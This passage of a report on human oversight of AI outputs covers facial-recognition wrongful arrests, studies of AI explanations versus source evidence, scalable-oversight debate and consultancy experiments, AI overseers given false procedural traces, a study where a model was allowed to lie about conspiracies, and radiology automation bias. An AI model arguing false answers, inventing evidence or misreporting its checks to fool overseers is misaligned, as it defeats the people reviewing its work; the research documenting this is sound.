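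The detective requested an arrest warrant the same day. His request described the search result as a "hit" and did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness. A sergeant with no investigative experience signed the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant without receiving the video.

Several facts could have exposed the error without any reference to the face search:

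- Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. Nobody asked him or his employer.
- A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, in good light, for about 25 seconds. The police took no statement.
- The police had a licence plate from other thefts that the detective attributed to the same man. It had no connection to Williams.
- Nobody collected fingerprints or DNA from the shop.

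Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still up to his face, and the officers realised he was not the man in it. "I just see a big Black guy," he said of the still (WGCU, 2020). Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest.

### Why a line-up can repeat the system's error

A line-up draws on the witness's memory, but it is not fully independent of the face search that produced the suspect, because both rely on resemblance to the culprit. If the search has found an innocent lookalike, the witness may well make the same mistake.

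Unlike someone found through facial recognition, an innocent person found through a fingerprint has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so someone who saw the culprit has a fair chance of noticing the error. A slide presentation published by Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, uses the example of Brandon Mayfield, an American whom investigators wrongly linked by a fingerprint to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

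Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the police make a second check. How much the check adds depends on how often it would also point to an innocent suspect. The percentages in the two middle columns are invented for illustration.

| Second check | Points to a guilty suspect | Points to an innocent suspect | Chance of guilt if it points to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
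| Line-up after a fingerprint match | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Line-up after a face search | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Phone location data | 90% | 2% | 98% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two. The witness is equally good at recognising the culprit in both line-ups, but after a face search the pick raises the chance of guilt by only five percentage points. If the witness would choose the lookalike as often as the culprit, the pick does not change the chance of guilt at all. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told The Washington Post that the software may find someone so similar that many people could not tell the difference: "Of course they're going to pick him." A detective who gives this pick the same weight as one that followed a fingerprint match is making the error of correlation neglect, as was the benefits reviewer who confirmed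 a flag by reading the same faulty register.

Experiments on line-ups support part of this reasoning. *Suspect-filler similarity* (2026) varied how closely the fillers, the other people in a line-up, shared a distinctive feature of the suspect. In an experiment with 4,915 participants, where the innocent suspect's feature only fitted the description of the culprit's, participants told guilty from innocent suspects better when the fillers' features were less similar. In a second experiment, with 1,964 participants, the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the culprit's, and participants did worse when the fillers' features were less similar. A face search makes the second situation more likely. The experiments varied only one feature, so they do not show how often witnesses pick an innocent person whose whole face resembles the culprit's.

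Several investigations can also seem to support each other when they all rest on one search. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who was arrested and spent six months in jail over bank frauds committed in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as the one in the first county's investigation. Officers compared the photos and thought they looked similar, but nobody checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

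The EU AI Act requires two people to separately verify certain biometric identifications. Both may still be misled about a match if they have only the same two photographs.

### What the Washington Post found, and later cases

Police have made other arrests like Williams's. A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 identified 75 police departments using facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the arrests broke the department's own rules.

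The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, and departments that keep and share good records may not be typical. Police can also arrest the right person without independent evidence. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still pending. The investigation therefore shows that the practice was widespread, but not how often it led to the wrong person being arrested.

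The Post also examined eight arrests known to be wrongful. Its counts of what went wrong, which Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* reproduces, overlap because several failures could occur in one case:

| Failure | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Police did not check an alibi | 6 |
| Police relied on a problematic witness statement | 6 |
| Police did not collect key evidence | 5 |
| Police ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
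| Police ignored evidence that contradicted their theory | 2 |

Christopher Gatlin's case combined several of these problems. After two men beat a security guard at a station near St. Louis, a detective ran a facial recognition search on a still image in which a coat hood and a surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. When officers showed him six photos, he first discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man, but they steered him back to Gatlin's. The guard's statement was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the case. An alibi check might not have cleared him, because police first approached him eight months after the attack and he could no longer prove where he had been.

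In one of the eight cases, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau after software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's surveillance footage. But the bank's investigator had sent the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 at the same branch on the day somebody else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. A reviewer comparing the faces, however carefully, would have confirmed the match. The transaction's time stamp or Vernau's bank records would have revealed the mistake, but according to his lawyer the police checked neither.

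By 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted 14 people wrongfully arrested in the United States after incorrect matches. Their list adds seven people to the Post's eight and omits Vernau, whose match was correct. Three of the arrests came after the Post published its investigation: Trevis Williams in New York City in April 2025, Angela Lipps in Tennessee that July and Beau Burgess in Orlando that August. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained the warrant for Lipps, apparently without checking whether she could have been in the area. In at least seven of the 14 cases, a witness had picked the person from a line-up after the face search.

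Most of the people on the list are Black. According to the Post, federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men.

### Rules on what must exist before a line-up or an arrest

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a $300,000 payment and new rules for Detroit's police. A federal court can enforce the rules for four years. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the full text.

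Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence gives independent reason to believe the suspect committed the crime. A face search alone is not enough. The line-up may not include a photo that came from the search, and only someone who saw the culprit in person may view it, which would have excluded the security consultant in the Williams case. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time.

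The directive requires police to have "additional independent reliable evidence" before they make an arrest or request a warrant. A face search combined with a line-up identification is explicitly not enough. The directive gives phone data, eyewitness testimony, a timeline and DNA as examples of other methods. The detective's commanding officer and the head of investigative operations must both approve the arrest or warrant request in writing, on a form with boxes for evidence such as a DNA match, a fingerprint match and phone records.

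The rules also limit facial recognition searches to serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, which would have ruled out a search over a watch theft. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. The paperwork must disclose the original probe image, any changes to it and anything that may make the result less reliable. It must also state when the candidate's photo was taken and how many other photos of that person are in the database. With this information, a detective in 2019 could have asked why Williams's newer licence photo had not matched. The lead form must also warn that a result is always false if the culprit is not in the database.

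The lead form still has no field for the candidate's rank or similarity score, and the directive does not require the second examiner to see the other candidates. The directive therefore still allows the kind of peer review that approved the Williams lead. Its main protection is the requirement that police gather evidence afterwards.

A narrower rule in Indiana law, *Use of facial recognition technology* (Indiana Code, 2025), bars police from holding a line-up after a face search unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. The rule is part of a set procedure for line-ups that has been in effect since July 2025, according to *Eyewitness identification procedures* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2025). A committee version of the bill (Indiana General Assembly, 2025) also allowed defendants to use a breach of the line-up rules to support a claim of mistaken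 identification. The rule on face searches does not specify whether an officer's own comparison of two photos counts as other evidence. It also has no effect if police skip the line-up and go straight to a warrant, as they did in Kimberlee Williams's case.

Under Maryland law, a face search can help establish probable cause for an arrest only if "additional, independently obtained evidence" supports it. Unlike Detroit's directive, the statute does not specify whether a line-up held after the search counts as such evidence. The ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that it does not, because a false match can bias the witness.

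### The case for face searches as leads, and whether the rules work

Police value face searches most when they have a picture and no name. A search can narrow hundreds of thousands of people to a handful, and a false lead does little harm if police then run a check that can clear the person. Federal investigators used face searches after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, along with phone location data and social media posts. The Washington Post reports that the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. Reader Supported News' *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* describes a federal case in which the authorities arrested a man after a face search, then used images from his devices and other evidence to convict him. He received a 35-year sentence.

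In these examples, police used the search as a lead and relied on other evidence to build the case. The trade publication Biometric Update therefore blames wrongful arrests on police practice instead of the software. This is partly right, since detectives could have cleared most of the eight people in the Post's review with routine checks. But the software's contribution is hard to judge. It performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photos, but nobody has independently tested it the way police normally use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Detroit's police department wanted to keep the technology, but its chief at the time of Williams's arrest guessed offhand that it would misidentify people 96% of the time if used alone.

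Warnings have often failed to prevent wrongful arrests. The Williams report had one in red ink, and the St. Louis policy told officers not to base any decision solely on a match. Peer review did not prevent another wrongful arrest in Detroit either. From September 2019 the city required two levels of review for each lead, and in 2020 its police leaders said this policy would have prevented the Williams arrest. In February 2023, with the policy still in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. That August the police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", as ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports.

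Yu and Wessler's list contains no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. This is only weak support for the idea that the evidence requirement is working, because wrongful arrests can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, for example, was arrested in 2021 but did not appear on the list until 2026.

Better evidence would have to come from the police's own records. Detroit's directive requires weekly figures on searches and leads, and a yearly evaluation that covers lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped. It does not expressly require a count of leads that pointed to the wrong person. The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, with a written record of the independent evidence in each case. The audit could show how often police acted without such evidence before the new rules, but someone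 would have to repeat it for later arrests to find out whether the rules changed anything.

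## Experiments that compare AI explanations with source evidence

In laboratory experiments, researchers give one group an AI system's explanation and another group the evidence, arrange for the system to be wrong some of the time, and count how many errors each group catches. The Williams and Allegheny cases don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun the Williams investigation with a detective who checks his alibi, and every Allegheny screener had the family's records.

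### Explanations that a person can check

The view that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer comes from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute it. Fok and Weld, both computer scientists, wanted to know why so many experiments had found explanations useless or even harmful. They counted explanations as useful only if a person working with the system did better than either the person or the system alone.

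Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding a route may mean trying every turn, but checking one only means following the line and looking for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick. If the line runs through a wall, that route fails, but the maze may still have another way out.

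Most explanations in the experiments they reviewed were of a different kind. A feature-importance chart ranks the inputs by how much each one moved the model's output. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the chart might show that age and earlier arrests raised the predicted risk. The reader learns what the model weighed, but not whether the prediction is right. The reason given can be plausible even when the answer is wrong, or so odd that the reader may reject a correct answer.

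Highlighting the source text behind an AI system's answer can be enough to verify the answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a system can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted source that names his birthplace, which is all the reader needs. If someone asks whether a film review is positive, the system might answer "yes" and highlight the opening praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. Both highlights show text that influenced the system, but the reader can't check the second answer without seeing the rest of the review.

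Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the system's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the system did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three were unclear because showing the answer and a confidence score without an explanation produced the same gain. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were sorting results others had already published. The evidence would be stronger if they had predicted the results in advance.

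In both successful examples, the person has the evidence as well as the explanation. They can check the route because the maze is on the screen, and Einstein's birthplace because the highlighted sentence comes from a source they trust. Without the maze, nobody could check the route. The benefits reviewer who reads "wages from a second employer" likewise cannot check it until the payroll return arrives.

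### The cost of checking

People may not check even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system, usually with 80% accuracy, named one as correct. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall. The team measured overreliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that people accepted.

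Drawing the route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50. The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the answer alone. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, and an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The same reasoning should apply to source records. A reviewer is more likely to read a bank statement that opens beside the flag than one that takes ten minutes to request, and more likely still if the office rewards correct decisions as well as fast ones.

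In the most successful version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers could colour the line only because they knew where the system had gone wrong, and an office that knew this would not need a reviewer.

### Fact-checking with passages or an explanation

A more direct comparison of explanations with evidence comes from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling readers. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16, which saw:

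- the claim alone;
- the claim and ten Wikipedia passages that a search tool had found;
- the claim and an explanation by GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT at the time;
- the claim, the passages and the explanation;
- the claim and two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for it and one against.

Overall, the explanations looked more useful than the passages. People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages.

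The results change when the claims GPT-3.5 judged correctly are separated from those it got wrong. The table gives each group's accuracy on both sets, including the groups that did not see the explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
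| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so they do not seem to have noticed anything unusual. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so someone who accepted every answer would have done better than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves.

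The passages protected people from being misled but did not help much with the difficult claims. The 54% is only five points above the result with no help, and with 16 people per group that difference could easily be chance. One likely reason the passages helped so little is that GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten passages, which lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5 was right on 80% of claims when the evidence was complete and 68% when it was not, so it erred more often when the readers' evidence was also incomplete. The study did not test whether readers would have done better by searching for evidence themselves.

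Adding the explanation to the passages seems to have made them less useful. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, accuracy was 43% with both and 54% with the passages alone. This gap could also be chance, but there is no sign that the two together worked better. An office that gives reviewers both the file and the system's reasons cannot assume that they will follow the file when the two conflict.

The participants' comments show how some of them caught wrong explanations. In the group that saw only the explanation, the most common way, at 41%, was noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that supported it. Participants who also had the passages used them to catch 64% of the wrong explanations they caught.

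Showing people two opposing arguments reduced the harm from wrong answers, but also made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument in favour also ranked him third, and the argument against ranked him fifth. A reader without the passages or a knowledge of baseball could only judge by which argument sounded better. About 42% of the reasons people gave in this group were about the relative strength of the two arguments.

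### Wrong advice with the patient's history on the page

Trained professionals can also follow bad advice even when they can see the facts against it. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw 17 short case descriptions, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation presented as the output of a machine-learning model. A third of these recommendations were wrong.

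Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one or 1 for the best. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.384 with correct recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance. With wrong recommendations, their average score fell to 0.299. It was lowest (0.262) when the wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation listing four features of the patient's history as reasons. The clinicians were about as confident as before.

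Every case description contained a fact that counted against certain drugs. In one case, the patient had heart disease due to high blood pressure, and the system wrongly recommended venlafaxine, which published guidelines advise against for such patients. The clinicians could have rejected it from the case description alone, so a lack of access to the facts did not cause the drop in their scores. Having the case facts may not be enough to prevent errors once a system has made a wrong recommendation.

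Another type of explanation gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians who saw it with a wrong recommendation scored 0.327. This smaller drop fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a clinician can check a rule against the patient's history, but the differences between types of explanation were too small to be reliable. The low score without advice also suggests that clinicians often disagree with specialists about the best drug, so a "wrong" recommendation is less clear-cut here than in a maze.

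### Judges who cannot read the text

Research on "scalable oversight" examines how people could supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. In several experiments, researchers deliberately withhold evidence from the judge, a person or model that must answer questions about a text only the AI systems can read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses a similar restriction for claims about COVID-19 and defends it as realistic, since people often have to assess an AI system's arguments without its sources.

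These experiments compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and the judge can usually question the system. The researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Supporters of debate hope that false arguments will fail because the opponent can expose them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard comprehension questions, each with two possible answers, about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, played the consultants and debaters. The judges were people or AI models.

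| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% | 92.5% |

Debate seems to have helped people nearly as much as reading the story. It closed 28 of the 29 percentage points between no help and the full text, while consultancy closed 18. However, the 89% accuracy for the full text comes from readers in an earlier study. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that everyone in that study answered correctly when given unlimited time, so readers with the story would probably score higher on these questions. If they answered every question correctly, debate would have closed 28 of 40 points. For the AI judges, debate closed about 60% of the gap.

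The team also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. AI judges made more correct decisions when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when consultants were. A consultant who argues for a false answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, while an opponent in a debate has an incentive to quote it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

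An ordinary AI system that explains its answer resembles a consultant, except that it normally gives the answer it considers right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested consultants that chose their own answers, using AI models as judges across nine tasks. On questions about a hidden article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, but the judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting correct ones.

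Kenton and colleagues also gave the judges the article itself. Every judge model did best this way, including the weakest, which gained nothing from a debate about the article. The team concluded that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model".

In tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics and general knowledge, judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone. This suggests debate helped with the articles largely because it gave judges evidence the researchers had withheld. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal draw a similar conclusion in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), based on earlier literature in which the advantage of debate shrinks once judges can see the passage.

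### What verified quotations add

The judges in these experiments had some access to the text because debaters and consultants could quote from it. A simple program compared each quotation with the original and marked it as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations.

Khan and colleagues then tested how much the quotation-verification tool contributed, with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and debater. The judge saw arguments without verified quotations, verified quotations without arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, it was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge worse at using the evidence, because the arguments let the side with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people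 find them more natural to read. They did not run this comparison with human judges.

They point out that without the tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful forms of debate to depend on evidence that the judge can verify. Kenton and colleagues doubt that such a convenient tool will be available in the situations that matter most.

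The quotation checker therefore gives the judge a narrow form of independent access. It can confirm only that a passage exists, but it does so without relying on either debater's word. The opposing debater can bring up passages that the other side left out. Someone reviewing a 600-page file in an hour might well do better with the checker and opposing debaters than with the file alone. In the benefits office, one AI system could quote the wage register and another could quote the employer's letter, while a program confirmed that both documents contain the quoted words. Without the program, the reviewer would have two fluent accounts and no way to tell which document was real.

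### Opposing AI systems in newer experiments

Later experiments used much stronger models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no special source text. The team collected 507 human judgments across five experiments and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

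Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no clear effect (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This supports debate over a single adviser, and in a harder setting than a story with quotations. But there were only two possible answers, so people who had heard both sides from a very capable model did only modestly better than chance. Khan's judges reached 88%. The questions and judges were different, so verified quotations cannot account for all of the gap, but the newer model's greater ability clearly did not close it.

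Groups did somewhat better. When several people voted after a debate and the researchers weighted the votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether it was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. In three of the five combinations of models tested, the critic improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge detecting more of the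 incorrect solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the unsuccessful combinations, judges checked much less after hearing from a critic and treated its view as testimony. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the first critique. A good critique of a program might give an input that makes the program fail. The judge can work through that input step by step because it has the program, just as one can check a route through the maze in Fok and Weld's comparison. Elasky and colleagues caution that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

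### Detailed traces and AI overseers

Organisations increasingly use one AI model to review another's work. The reviewing model often also receives a procedural trace, which is a written account of the steps the first model claims to have taken. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models as overseers and found a problem other than the carelessness one might expect a reassuring trace to cause.

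In each of the 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met every requirement or failed exactly one. The overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation after seeing the candidates and extracts from customer reviews. The extracts always included one that exposed the error. Only the trace and the labels on the reviews varied. In its most extreme form, the trace included a false claim that the assistant had specifically checked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

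Across 4,551 judgments, overseers rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations on average, whatever the trace claimed. But they also rejected more correct recommendations as the traces became more detailed. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones hardly changed, but they became more willing to reject both. The team calculated that accepting a wrong recommendation would have to be about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one for the detailed trace to be worth having.

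The effect of the traces varied widely between models. With the most extreme trace, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% without a trace. The rejection rates of two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen was almost equally confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it correctly accepted one, so a person could not have used its confidence to find the mistakes.

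In about 60% of the false alarms with unlabelled reviews, the overseer explained that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated this explanation and cut Qwen's false alarm rate under the most extreme trace from 96% to 65%. Access to evidence is much less useful if the reviewer cannot connect it to the decision. A benefits office could create the same problem by collecting payslips in one folder without showing whose they are.

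These overseers always had the evidence that exposed the errors, and they caught errors despite false assurances. This result fits the argument for access, but the experiment did not test overseers without the evidence, so it cannot show how many errors they would have missed. It also included no human overseers, who may react differently to a long account of careful work.

### Could better AI make access unnecessary?

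As models improve, the case for relying on their explanations gets stronger in one respect. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read explanations were right 87% of the time when the explanation was correct and 35% when it was wrong. People who read the passages were right 79% and 54% of the time on the same claims. If these rates held, the two groups would do about equally well with a model that is right on 70% of claims. With a model that is right on 95%, people reading explanations would be right 84% of the time and people reading passages 78%.

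But accepting everything the second model produced would score 95%. People with explanations would score higher than people with passages because they agree with the model more often, including when it is wrong. They would catch only 35% of its errors, while people with passages would catch 54%. These last two figures matter most to an office that employs reviewers to find errors. The calculation assumes that newer models' mistakes are as easy to spot as GPT-3.5's, but they could be easier or harder.

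More convincing explanations will not necessarily help people spot mistakes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, although later corrections reversed the effect. People also rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. An honest system that makes a mistake differs from one instructed to deceive, but a reader who has only the argument faces the same difficulty with both.

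An opposing AI system addresses the problem better than a more polished explanation does, because it can point out what the first system left out. How far it can replace access to the case facts depends on what the judge can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes this explicit for conversations between a person and a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both rates can be low for arithmetic, but a reviewer without records cannot check a stranger's wages.

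Debate also cannot correct false evidence that both sides rely on. In the experiments with hidden texts, the text determined the right answer, so a verified quotation was always true of the case, but real files can contain errors. If the claimant's register entry shows another person's wages, two AI systems that can read only the register will both quote it, and the quotation checker will confirm it. The system arguing for the claimant could suggest that the entry is a mistake, but it could say the same about every other entry. Somebody has to obtain the bank statement to show that this one is wrong.

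## Radiology: readers who see both the scan and the AI result

A radiologist who works with AI normally has the scan and the AI result on the same screen. The scan is the main evidence in the case, and nobody has to request it. Radiology is therefore a good test of whether access to the evidence is enough for a reviewer to catch wrong outputs. The clinicians who followed wrong advice on antidepressants had the patient's history on the page, which suggests that access may not be enough.

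### Wrong suggestions beside the mammogram

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

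| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong.

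These figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI system was simulated and had a high error rate. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same 12 images without one.

In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The system missed the cancer in 14 cases. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers on their own and 39% with the AI system.

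The 39% matters as much as the drop, because readers with the images still found some of the cancers even though the AI result alone gave almost no reason to call these women back for further tests. Readers needed the scan to catch these errors, but having it was not always enough.

### Why readers missed cancers that were in front of them

Even without AI, radiologists sometimes miss an abnormality, or notice it and misjudge it. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) cites estimates that 14% to 35% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two rounds of screening, had visible signs on an earlier mammogram that radiologists overlooked or misread.

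An AI result can change where people look. Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes in an earlier study, and AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the figures. Without AI, readers looked at 11.1% of the breast area and spent 4.4 seconds on the lesion region. With AI, they looked at 9.5% and spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion region. This is a good use of time if the system has marked the cancer, but if it has marked nothing or the wrong place, the reader has searched less of the image. A small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite effect on coverage, so AI marks do not always narrow the search.

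In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when the AI system had missed a cancer (0.44 instead of 0.47). That difference can hardly explain a fall of 32 percentage points by itself. Readers probably also saw some of the cancers and dismissed them because the system had not marked them.

False marks did much less harm. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the system's three marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

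False marks are also easier to catch than missing ones. A reader can check a false mark by inspecting one spot, but can find a missing one only by searching the whole image as if the system were not there. The same applies to a benefits office whose reviewers see the claims a system has flagged but rarely open those it has passed.

### What AI predictions and patient histories added

A larger experiment separated the value of an AI prediction from that of additional case facts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

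- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray and AI predictions;
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history;
- the X-ray, the AI predictions and the history.

The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history was at the fifth level of access, which is information the system never had. A patient's history can settle a diagnosis that is uncertain from the image alone. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and a tumour is more likely if the patient has no cough.

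For each patient, radiologists estimated the probability of certain findings and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Many such findings have no definitive test, so the economists compared the participants' answers with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

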